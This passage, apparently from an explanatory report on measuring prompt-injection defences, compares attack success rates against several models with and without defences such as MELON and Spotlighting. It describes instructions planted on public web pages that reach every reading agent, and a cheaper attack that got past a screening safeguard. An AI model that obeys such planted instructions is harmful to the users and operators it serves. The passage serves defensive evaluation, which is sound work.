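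In one scenario of the human test by Nasr's team, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. The participants eventually beat every challenge in the competition, so MELON didn't make the system secure, but someone with only a few attempts would probably have failed. Results for other defences were mixed. With Spotlighting, the success rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% against Grok 4, a model from xAI, but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% against a smaller Gemini model. Nasr and colleagues caution that these averages mix skilled participants with beginners.

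The argument is weaker when attempts take little effort. Anthropic points out that an instruction planted on a public web page reaches every agent that reads the page. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, an attacker would expect about two successes for every 1,000 readings, without having to try again. Nasr's team also rejects defences that hold only because the attacker lacks a day or so of computing time on ordinary hardware.

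The number of attempts doesn't fully describe an attacker's budget, because some attackers use their attempts more skillfully than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a model that screens requests and answers cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard. The 3% was accurate for the first attack but underestimated what another attacker could achieve with a smaller budget.
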